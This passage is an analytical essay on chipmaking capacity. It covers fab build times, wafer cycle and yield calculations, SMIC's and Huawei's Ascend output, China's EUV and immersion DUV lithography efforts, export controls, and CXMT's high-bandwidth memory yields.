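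VerWey's much larger dataset covers about 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and South-East Asia (781). The average for US fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, compared with 22 in the US.

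These averages probably understate how long a new advanced fab takes. VerWey counted only fabs that had started production by December 2020, so the sample leaves out abandoned and unfinished projects, which shortens the figures for the 2010s the most. The averages also exclude the time spent getting permits and end at the start of production, when a fab may be making very few wafers. VerWey adds that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the large advanced fabs in China, so China's record is better evidence about its builders and officials than about its chipmakers. Still, China puts up fab buildings about eight months faster than the United States, and its difficulties start with the machines that go inside them.

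### Machines and recipes

Equipment accounts for more than 80% of the cost of a fab, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. One EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers. Once a machine is in place, engineers from its manufacturer work with the chipmaker's staff to connect it, calibrate it and run test wafers through it.

TSMC's first Arizona fab took two years to get from its first machines, in December 2022, to volume production in late 2024. TSMC said in 2023 that it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. It hopes to take a year at most at the second fab. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that machines would start moving in during the fourth quarter of 2026, and *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes,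 2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for production.

While the machines are being installed, engineers transfer the process, which consists of thousands of settings such as temperature, gas flow and timing. Two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, so the settings that work in Taiwan need adjusting in Arizona. TSMC's first Arizona fab now has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. But TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan at first. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei explained that production of a new process must stay close to research and development.

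A company that has no process to transfer must also develop or license one. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said that developing a process like the company's next one, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". TSMC benefits if its business looks hard to enter, but it also has the best record in the industry.

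### Why a wafer takes months

An advanced processor has about 60 to 80 patterned layers. For each one, machines deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with photoresist, print the pattern, etch it, clean the wafer and measure the result. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per layer, so a chip with 70 layers spends roughly ten to fifteen weeks in the fab. SMIC's wafers probably take longer than comparable ones made with EUV, because DUV machines have to repeat several of these steps to print one fine layer.

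A wafer spends much of its time in a fab waiting for a machine. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the time the machine is busy. Raising *u* from 80% to 95% makes the average wait almost five times as long in this model. Fabs can move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue, but this makes the others wait longer. A fab that keeps its machines busier in an emergency can produce more wafers, but they take longer on average.

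The long cycle also slows learning. An engineer who changes an early step must wait about three months to see the effect on finished chips, which allows about four rounds of trial and correction a year. Engineers partly get around this by running many experiments at once and by testing short sequences of steps separately. But any experiment that depends on the results of an earlier one still has to wait for them.

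Customers then have to qualify the line by checking that their own design works, and keeps working, when made there. A standard reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Including the time to make and package the test chips, qualification takes about half a year, or longer if the first batch fails. AMD has already done this for a server processor made in Phoenix, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

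Output then rises gradually, even at TSMC's home sites. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its share was too small to appear in TSMC's breakdown of wafer revenue for the first quarter of 2026, and was 3% in the second. It reached 8% in the third quarter, according to 张 (Zhang)'s Chinese-language transcript of the October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. The 3-nanometre process, in production since late 2022, accounted for 33%.

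| Step | Approximate duration | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 12–18 months for a large US fab; much less on a prepared site | A company can finish it before deciding to build |
| Construction and clean room | 19–20 months in Taiwan with design and permits; about 3 years in the US and Europe | Partly, as workers can install machines in finished areas |
| Delivery and installation of machines | 1 to 2 years | With process transfer |
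| Process transfer and first wafers | 6–12 months, or two to four passes through the line | With installation |
| Customer qualification | About 6 months | With early yield work |
| Yield improvement and rise to full output | 1–2 years | Continues throughout production |

The figures for process transfer and qualification are rough estimates based on the length of the wafer cycle. All durations assume that the process already works elsewhere.

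### Recent factories and their schedules

The first Arizona fab opened in 2024, roughly when TSMC had originally planned, although the company had for a time expected 2025. TechPowerUp puts the time from groundbreaking to production at nearly five years, which is right only if the count starts near the 2020 announcement. TSMC (2022) gave a target of 2026 for the second fab when it announced that construction had begun. The company later changed the target to 2028, then to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, January 2026), and most recently to the third quarter of 2027. The second fab's building was finished in 2025. The schedule for the third fab is less settled. Focus Taiwan expected its machines to start arriving in late 2026, while Chen gives September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026, without a production date.

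TSMC's first fab at Kumamoto in Japan went faster. Construction began in April 2022, with crews working around the clock, and volume production began on schedule in December 2024. But Kumamoto makes much older types of chip, from 12 to 28 nanometres, which have fewer layers to get right and need no EUV machines. TSMC originally planned to open a second Kumamoto fab by the end of 2027 with a somewhat more advanced process, but it now plans to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2028.

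Samsung and Intel have had longer delays, largely for commercial reasons. Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024, but had trouble finding customers. It delayed the opening to 2025, which TrendForce blamed on the lack of American subsidies, and then to 2026. In July 2025 it signed Tesla as a large customer for the fab. Intel began its Ohio project in September 2022 with a target of 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031 to save money until demand appeared. Meanwhile, Intel finished Fab 52 in Arizona, which had its own product divisions as customers.

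Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in August 2022, is the closest to a true newcomer. It licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM, sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in New York State to learn it, and broke ground on its factory in Hokkaido in September 2023. Its pilot line started in April 2025 and produced working test transistors that July, 22 months after groundbreaking. Mass production is planned for 2027. Japan's government has paid for most of this, and Rapidus can buy EUV machines, so it has had about the best start a newcomer could hope for.

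| Factory | Construction began | First target | Volume production, actual or latest target | Time from start of construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | 2024 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | By December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | About 4¾ years |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
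| Samsung Taylor | 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 2026 (target as of 2025) | About 4 years |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | September 2021 | 2024 | Late 2025 | About 4 years |
| Intel Ohio | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030–31 (target as of February 2025) | 8 years or more |
| Rapidus | September 2023 | 2027 | 2027 (target) | About 4 years |

Every advanced fab here took or will take at least three and a half years, compared with an average of about two in VerWey's data. The Ohio and Taylor fabs are weak evidence of how fast anyone could build, because their owners chose to slow down.

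### Which delays money can shorten

Money helps most before the machines arrive. A government or company can buy land, obtain permits and put up a building years before it knows whether it will need them. The building makes up only 20–40% of a fab's cost by VerWey's estimate, and less than 20% by Exyte's. TSMC could bring its second Arizona fab forward when customers asked because the building was already finished. Extra pay also lets crews work day and night, as they did in Kumamoto, but it does not quickly produce experienced fab builders. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* lists the shortage of these builders among the main problems in the United States.

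The quickest way to add capacity is to use an existing fab. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and shifting work between processes. It can also build new fabs quickly where it has staff, suppliers and land close together. According to Zhang, TSMC decided in October 2026 to add another 3-nanometre fab at its Tainan site and expects volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later.

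Buyers can pay extra to get machines sooner, but toolmakers can build only so many. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that it expected no bottlenecks because it places its orders well in advance, but by October it was describing the supply of equipment as tight. A company that starts ordering only when it loses its supplier has to wait behind customers like TSMC, and a Chinese company may not be allowed to order at all.

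Money helps least with steps that have to happen in sequence. It can't shorten a 1,000-hour test or give engineers results from a wafer that is still in the fab. With a finished building, a proven process and machines ready to install, a reasonable minimum is about a year to the start of volume production. The first large batch of AI chips would follow about five months later, if Epoch AI is right about the time from new wafer to finished chip. None of the factories in the table has done it that quickly.

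### Yield and the size of the die

A fab's output of good dies is the number of wafers it starts, times the number of dies that fit on a wafer, times the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Large AI dies lower the last two, because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to have a defect. The yield is *Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the density of defects.

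As an example, Epoch AI takes Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² (1.37 cm²) phone processor, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. The formula then gives a defect density of −ln(0.70)/1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, allowing for dies lost at the round edge.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
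|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 460 | 70% | 320 |
| 400 mm² (one of two in Huawei's Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| 665 mm² (one of two in the Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² (near the largest a machine can print) | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend uses two dies, so one wafer provides enough for about 25 of the 2026 chip, the 950, but only seven of the 2025 chip, the 910C. Huawei accepted a slower chip in exchange, with about half an H100's arithmetic speed instead of three-quarters. A wafer of 950 dies still provides the equivalent of about 12.5 H100s, compared with about 5 for a wafer of 910C dies. Huawei probably saw less reason to conserve wafers in 2025, when many of its 910C dies came from TSMC, whose production had far fewer defects.

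The formula is too pessimistic for two reasons. Designers include spare cores, so they can switch off a damaged one and still sell the die. Defects also tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. A common correction for clustering, fitted to the same phone chip with a 70% yield, gives 41% for a 400 mm² die, 26% for 665 mm² and 22% for 800 mm². Smaller dies still have higher yields, but by a smaller margin. Epoch AI's 70% is an assumption, so SMIC's true yields could be higher or lower than any of these.

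Large dies also gain the most when a fab reduces its defects. If SMIC halved its defect density, the yield of the phone processor would rise from 70% to 84%, while that of an 800 mm² die would rise from 12% to 35%. For the larger die, this would increase output by as much as building nearly two more fabs of the same size. SMIC can therefore produce more AI chips either by adding machines or by reducing defects.

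### SMIC's capacity and the limit on Ascend output

SMIC does not publish how many advanced wafers it can make. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that its capacity for processes of 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called these figures conservative. They also pointed to new fabs that they believe Huawei owns and runs, whose combined output could exceed SMIC's. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

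Their forecast that SMIC would stop limiting Ascend production relies on these figures and on a claim that 20,000 wafers a month or fewer would give Huawei millions of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of that size, including defective ones. At an 18% yield, those wafers would provide about 280,000 working dies a month, or 3.4 million a year, so the claim makes sense if they meant millions a year.

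Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is a better test. It puts output at 1.5 million chips, made up of 1.07 million versions of the 950 and 430,000 910Cs. Using the yields in the table and assuming that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, the 950s need about 4,400 wafers a month and the 910Cs about 6,300. The total is under 11,000, less than a fifth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026. If SMIC's defect density were twice as high, the 950s alone would need about 12,500 wafers a month. That would still be within the expected capacity, although Huawei would have little reason to make the 910C at SMIC.

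Huawei's phone processors need the same wafers. At 320 good dies per wafer, making 40 million of them a year would use another 10,000 wafers a month. SMIC also makes AI chips for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC preferred phone chips because small dies are better business. Even with this extra demand, SMIC would have spare capacity in 2026 if its capacity is anywhere near the estimate.

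Patel and colleagues were probably right that memory is the tighter limit in 2026, but they underestimated how many chips Huawei would find memory for. They expected fewer than a million Ascends that year without more foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory of a kind China makes in quantity. Each of those chips still needs two logic dies, so getting around the memory shortage increases the number of wafers Huawei needs.

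There is also little evidence that SMIC can make large dies in volume. Huawei has had a stockpile of TSMC dies to draw on, so 2026 is the first real test.

Wafers could become the limit again later in the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory supply in 2030 would be enough for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. At the 950's yield and speed, that would take roughly 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month, more than all the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2027. Faster chips will not reduce the number of wafers much if their speed comes from more silicon. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028, but the process it is likely to use by then is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them. Halving the defect density would help more, cutting the requirement to between 60,000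 and 90,000 wafers a month.

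## Replacing the machines that make chips

If wafer supply limits Huawei's output again, SMIC will need more machines, and lithography machines are the hardest to replace. Chinese chipmakers still produce all their advanced chips on ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and Dutch controls restrict sales of its more advanced DUV models.

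### Light and the size of a transistor

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. Light spreads as it passes through the lens, so lines that are too close together blur into one. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch, and the smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is

*p* = 2 × *k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Engineers can lower *k* with various optical tricks, but never below 0.25 in a single exposure.

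The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, which raises *NA* to 1.35. The formula gives a minimum pitch of about 71 nm, and fabs reach about 76 nm in practice. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 40 nm apart, and those on a 5-nanometre-class chip about 30 nm, so an immersion machine can't print either in one exposure. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and can print a pitch of 29 nm in one exposure, even with an *NA* of 0.33 and a fairly relaxed *k* of 0.35.

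### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the light comes from plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, made by hitting droplets of molten tin with lasers 50,000 times a second. The mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and take months to make.

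The forecasting group AI Futures Project reports in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML has secured its most important suppliers. It bought its light-source maker, Cymer, in 2013, and it owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics for ASML alone. Its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

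ASML also needed customers to fund its EUV machine before it worked. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company during more than a decade of development, but ASML still almost ran out of money, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never turned EUV into a commercial product.

### Printing each layer several times

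SMIC gets around the limit of DUV by splitting one fine pattern into several coarse ones. In the simplest version, the machine prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and the fab etches those lines into a hard film on the wafer. The fab then coats the wafer again, shifts the next pattern by 40 nm, and prints and etches the lines in between.

The second pattern has to land precisely. Lines with a pitch of 40 nm are about 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, so a pattern that lands 5 nm off narrows a gap by a quarter. Engineers call this placement accuracy overlay. Tom's Hardware reports an overlay of 2.5 nm for ASML's leading immersion machines.

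Another method depends less on overlay. The fab prints lines 80 nm apart and deposits a thin film over them. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each line, and then removes the lines themselves. Each line leaves two thin walls, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. A fab that starts with lines 120 nm apart and does this twice gets a pitch of 30 nm. The fab still needs further exposures to cut the resulting lines to length, and those need good overlay.

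A layer that takes one EUV exposure can therefore take three or four DUV exposures, with extra rounds of deposition, etching and cleaning. ASML's fastest immersion machines expose about 330 wafers an hour, so at four exposures per layer they complete that layer on only about 80 wafers an hour. Every extra step also adds defects. If the extra steps raise the defect density by 0.1 per square centimetre, then by the simple yield formula 87% of the phone processors that would otherwise have worked still do, but only 51% of the 665 mm² dies.

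SMIC has used this approach to reach its newest process, N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that a teardown found N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, and that the chip is of production quality. TechInsights doubts that N+3 is viable for data-centre AI chips, because it expects low yields on dies that large, but Epoch AI believes that Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3. Both could be right, since TechInsights is judging commercial success. Huawei can't buy the chips elsewhere, so it may accept lower yields than a company with a choice of foundries would.

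### Half the density until 2030

Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors.

Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million, but TSMC aims to start production of its A16 process by 2028 and A14 by 2029. SMIC could go further with DUV by adding more exposures, but this would lower throughput and increase risk. The forecast assumes that SMIC gets no EUV machines this decade, so it depends on how close China is to a working EUV machine of its own.

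### China's EUV machines

A machine that produces EUV light is a long way from printing working chips, and further still from printing them in volume. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and research centres such as IMEC in Belgium began installing its machines in 2006. Samsung first used EUV commercially in 2018 and TSMC in 2019. TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which relies on EUV much more heavily, followed in 2020.

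Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced working chips. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that it still had not exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, and volume production would come later.

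| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype produces EUV light | 2001 | Early 2025 |
| Machines print chips for research | From 2006 | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (people close to the project) |
| Machines make chips in volume | 2018–20 | 2037–44 (AI Futures Project) |

AI Futures Project based its range on ASML's history, using two methods. The first uses the 23 years between the founding of an American EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when serious work began, gives 2044. The second treats the Shenzhen prototype as equal to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. That assumption is generous to China, because the Shenzhen machine has not printed anything. If China prints its first working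 chips in 2030 and then needs the 11 to 13 years that ASML took to go from research machines to commercial use, volume production would begin between 2041 and 2043.

Analysts at the bank UBS also think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the analysts put China roughly where ASML was in 2004.

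China could move faster than ASML did because it already knows which approach works. ASML tried xenon for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. The Shenzhen team includes retired ASML engineers, some working under false names, and people involved told Reuters that the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The project also has state funding. AI Futures Project thinks AI could speed up the software and simulation work, though experiments with physical materials would still take time.

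But the prototype also shows how much China still lacks. Its builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. They have struggled most to match Zeiss's optics. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the two main types of DUV light and have barely started on EUV photoresist, so a finished Chinese machine could still depend on Japanese chemicals.

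The most recent announcement came in October 2026, when Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype light source for EUV machines with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that mass production is three to five years away and identifies power and long-term stability as the main problems. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, 40 times the prototype's 15, and the number of wafers a machine can expose per hour rises roughly with the power of its source. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method.

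In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho suggests that Chinese announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects need to show results to attract funding.

### China's immersion DUV machines

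China is closer to making its own immersion DUV machines, which would let SMIC expand its current processes. In July 2026 Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from China's older lithography firm, SMEE, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

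The machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several. No figures for its speed or overlay are public. An earlier Yuliangsheng machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, has been compared with an ASML model from 2008. Many critical components still come from Japan, and supply delays limited 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

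Even 20 machines would matter for AI chips if they worked well. Suppose each exposes 100 wafers an hour, runs 70% of the time, and must expose each wafer 40 times. Each machine could then process about 1,260 wafers a month, and 20 machines about 25,000, more than twice what Huawei's Ascend chips probably need in 2026. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month, would take 80 to 120 such machines. But the first machines are going to several companies, including Hua Hong, which makes older types of chip, and the memory maker CXMT, so SMIC will have only some of them for AI chips.

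Forecasts for when the machines will work well differ by several years. UBS expects high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031. AI Futures Project, writing before the news about Aishengna, estimated 2032 to 2038 for large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines in 7-nanometre production. Some of the difference arises because the two forecasts cover different milestones. A fab could use hundreds of immersion machines to make 28-nanometre chips before any was accurate enough for 7-nanometre ones. Chinese academics and industry executives have proposed a target for the next few years that fits the later dates better, because it includes only the trial operation of an all-Chinese 7-nanometre line.

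China's record is also a reason for caution. SMEE, founded in 2002, has sold very few of its 90-nanometre machines, and a 28-nanometre model that a shareholder announced in 2023 never went into use. Unlike SMEE, Aishengna has customers who need its machines and can test them on real wafers.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

Repeated patterning shifts some of the work from lithography to deposition and etching machines, and to the inspection machines that measure overlay and look for defects. Chinese companies are much more successful at making deposition and etching machines than lithography machines.

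China's semiconductor industry association reported that domestic suppliers received 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, compared with about 10% three years earlier. The share passed 40% in etching and deposition and reached 25% in measurement and inspection. In lithography it was 18%, mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its total for all of 2020.

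These shares cover fabs of every kind, most of which make older chips, so they are weak evidence of how much of the equipment on SMIC's N+3 line is Chinese. The Chinese memory maker YMTC is better evidence. About half of its equipment came from American suppliers before the United States restricted the company in 2022, and it is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese tools. But YMTC makes flash memory, which gets its density by stacking many layers. Stacking depends heavily on deposition and etching, and needs less precise lithography than making a processor does.

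### Parts, service and stockpiles

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance. The gas laser in an immersion lithography machine fires about 6,000 pulses a second, and its chamber wears out after tens of billions of pulses. A laser that fires a third of the time produces about 60 billion pulses a year, so a busy machine needs a new chamber roughly once a year. Lenses also degrade, and moving parts drift out of alignment. ASML's engineers supply the parts and have the software and experience to recalibrate the machine.

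No advanced fab has had to run for years without ASML's help, so the rate of decline is uncertain. The first effect would probably be poorer overlay, which would spoil the finest layers while the machines could still print coarser ones. A fab would therefore lose the ability to make AI chips before simpler products. For example, if a fab lost 15% of its remaining machines each year, it would have 72% left after two years and 44% after five. Stripping broken machines for parts would slow the decline, and a two-year stock of spares would postpone most of it by about two years.

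Past withdrawals by American toolmakers suggest that timing matters a great deal. Fujian Jinhua lost the toolmakers' engineers just before it started production, and its factory never ran as planned. YMTC lost their support in 2022, when its fabs were already running, and it stayed in business. A running fab already has a working process and its own technicians who know the machines.

To prepare for a loss of service, Chinese fabs have been using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware. They have also bought equipment early. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its spending on chipmaking equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024. Its share of ASML's system sales has since dropped from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC's current output therefore reflects export rules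 from several years ago, and a new ban on sales would take a year or more to affect its production. A ban on servicing, which a bill before Congress would impose, would affect machines already in use.

### Do tool controls outlast chip controls?

The case for controlling tools rests on how hard they are to obtain and copy. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, and Chinese companies have rented them in foreign data centres, but an EUV machine weighs 180 tonnes and is of little use without its maker's engineers. Chip controls also matter less as Chinese chips improve, and tool controls slow that improvement. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that China's state funding often produces duplicated projects and keeps unviable ones alive. The heads of YMTC and Naura and a co-founder of SMIC partly agree. In March 2026 they jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".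 Aishengna's merger of rival teams looks like an attempt to fix this.

Critics of the controls argue that the restrictions gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Machines improve when fabs run real wafers on them and report the faults, but Chinese fabs preferred foreign machines, which gave better yields. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine. The controls have since removed many of the foreign options, and since the end of 2025 Beijing has required at least half the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese. American Affairs describes two competing groups of toolmakers, one led by Huawei, under heavy pressure to get their machines into commercial production.

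The growth in domestic purchases since 2022 supports the critics, although Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls and would have subsidised it anyway. The controls have helped Chinese toolmakers most in etching and deposition, where they already had usable products, and controls on those tools will probably become ineffective first. In lithography, the controls have so far led to only a few machines, which are still being tested.

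Whether stricter controls on lithography would be worth it depends on how much they would speed up China's development of its own machines. SMIC has little reason to risk its yield on Aishengna's machines while it can still buy ASML's older immersion models, but a complete ban would change that. Even if a ban brought AI Futures Project's mid-2030s date forward by three years, SMIC would have to wait until the early 2030s for Chinese machines that could make 7-nanometre chips in volume, and its ASML machines would be wearing out in the meantime.

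## High-bandwidth memory as the present limit

Lithography could hold China back into the 2030s, but in 2026 Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). During trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but, as Patel and colleagues noted, did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This suggests that HBM was the more pressing need, but only weakly, since negotiators may also ask for whatever they think they can get.

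### How memory dies become a stack

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. Memory makers print them on wafers with much the same machines that foundries use for processors. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines to the processor, while a stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, has 1,024. A circuit board has no room for that many lines, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor, where space is limited, and the maker therefore stacks the dies.

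To connect the dies vertically, the maker etches thousands of narrow holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), into each wafer and fills them with copper. It then glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds the back until the wafer is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Grinding exposes the ends of the copper so that each die can connect to the one below. After testing the dies and cutting up the wafer, the maker stacks working dies, usually eight or twelve at a time, on a base die that carries data to and from the processor.

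Tiny solder bumps join the stacked dies. Some makers press and heat each die onto the stack with a film of glue. SK Hynix melts all the solder at once and fills the gaps with a liquid resin, which also helps carry heat away. Outsiders disagree about which method China's CXMT uses, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Makers test each finished stack again before selling it.

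HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies of the same capacity, and more of them fail during manufacturing. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM.

A lack of equipment hinders China less in making HBM than in lithography. Epoch AI finds that American controls cover the machines that fill TSVs with copper and some of those that etch them, but few of the machines for grinding, cutting and bonding. In 2025 CXMT could still buy advanced TSV equipment from Japan, according to Patel and colleagues. The newest stacking machines were restricted, but older ones could stack memory more slowly at little extra cost.

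### Why each extra layer adds losses

One bad layer ruins a whole stack, including its good dies. If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a stack of *n* layers succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. A maker that gets 95% of layers right gets 66% of its eight-layer stacks right and 54% of its twelve-layer stacks.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
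|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

A maker that raises its yield per layer from 95% to 99% gets 39% more eight-layer stacks from the same dies, and 64% more twelve-layer stacks. The formula probably overestimates the yield of tall stacks, because thin dies warp and crack under heat, and both problems get worse with more layers.

The formula also shows why makers test dies before stacking them. Wang and colleagues assume that only about 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 pass the test, and that 70% of stacks built from tested dies work, which implies a success rate of nearly 96% per layer. Multiplying 35% by 70% gives an overall yield of about 25%. If CXMT stacked dies without testing them, about one stack in 4,400 would work.

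Most of CXMT's yield loss occurs before stacking, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking the company's major obstacle. Out of 100 dies, 65 fail before stacking and about ten more end up in bad stacks, so better stacking alone could raise the overall yield only from 25% to 35%. Stacking will matter more if CXMT moves to twelve layers, which Wang and colleagues expect to lower the yield further.

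Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives similar figures for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs roughly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of stacks, even if their dies are the same size.

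### Samsung's trouble and CXMT's schedule

A chip designer has to test each new generation of HBM with its own processor before buying in volume, because a stack that fails after packaging usually ruins the processor too. Samsung has the largest DRAM capacity in the world but still had trouble winning HBM customers. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that it had failed to get into the supply chain for Western AI chips, which left it with HBM to sell to China. It has since recovered, with 33% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK Hynix's 50%. Even the leading makers still struggle with cracked dies and heat in twelve-layer HBM4, the newest generation on sale, according to Wang and colleagues.

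CXMT has far less experience. The city of Hefei and the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming founded it in 2016. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from Qimonda and from American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies. It made its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating losses of about 37 billion yuan. It is now the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM, so it has already solved many of the problems of making memory dies.

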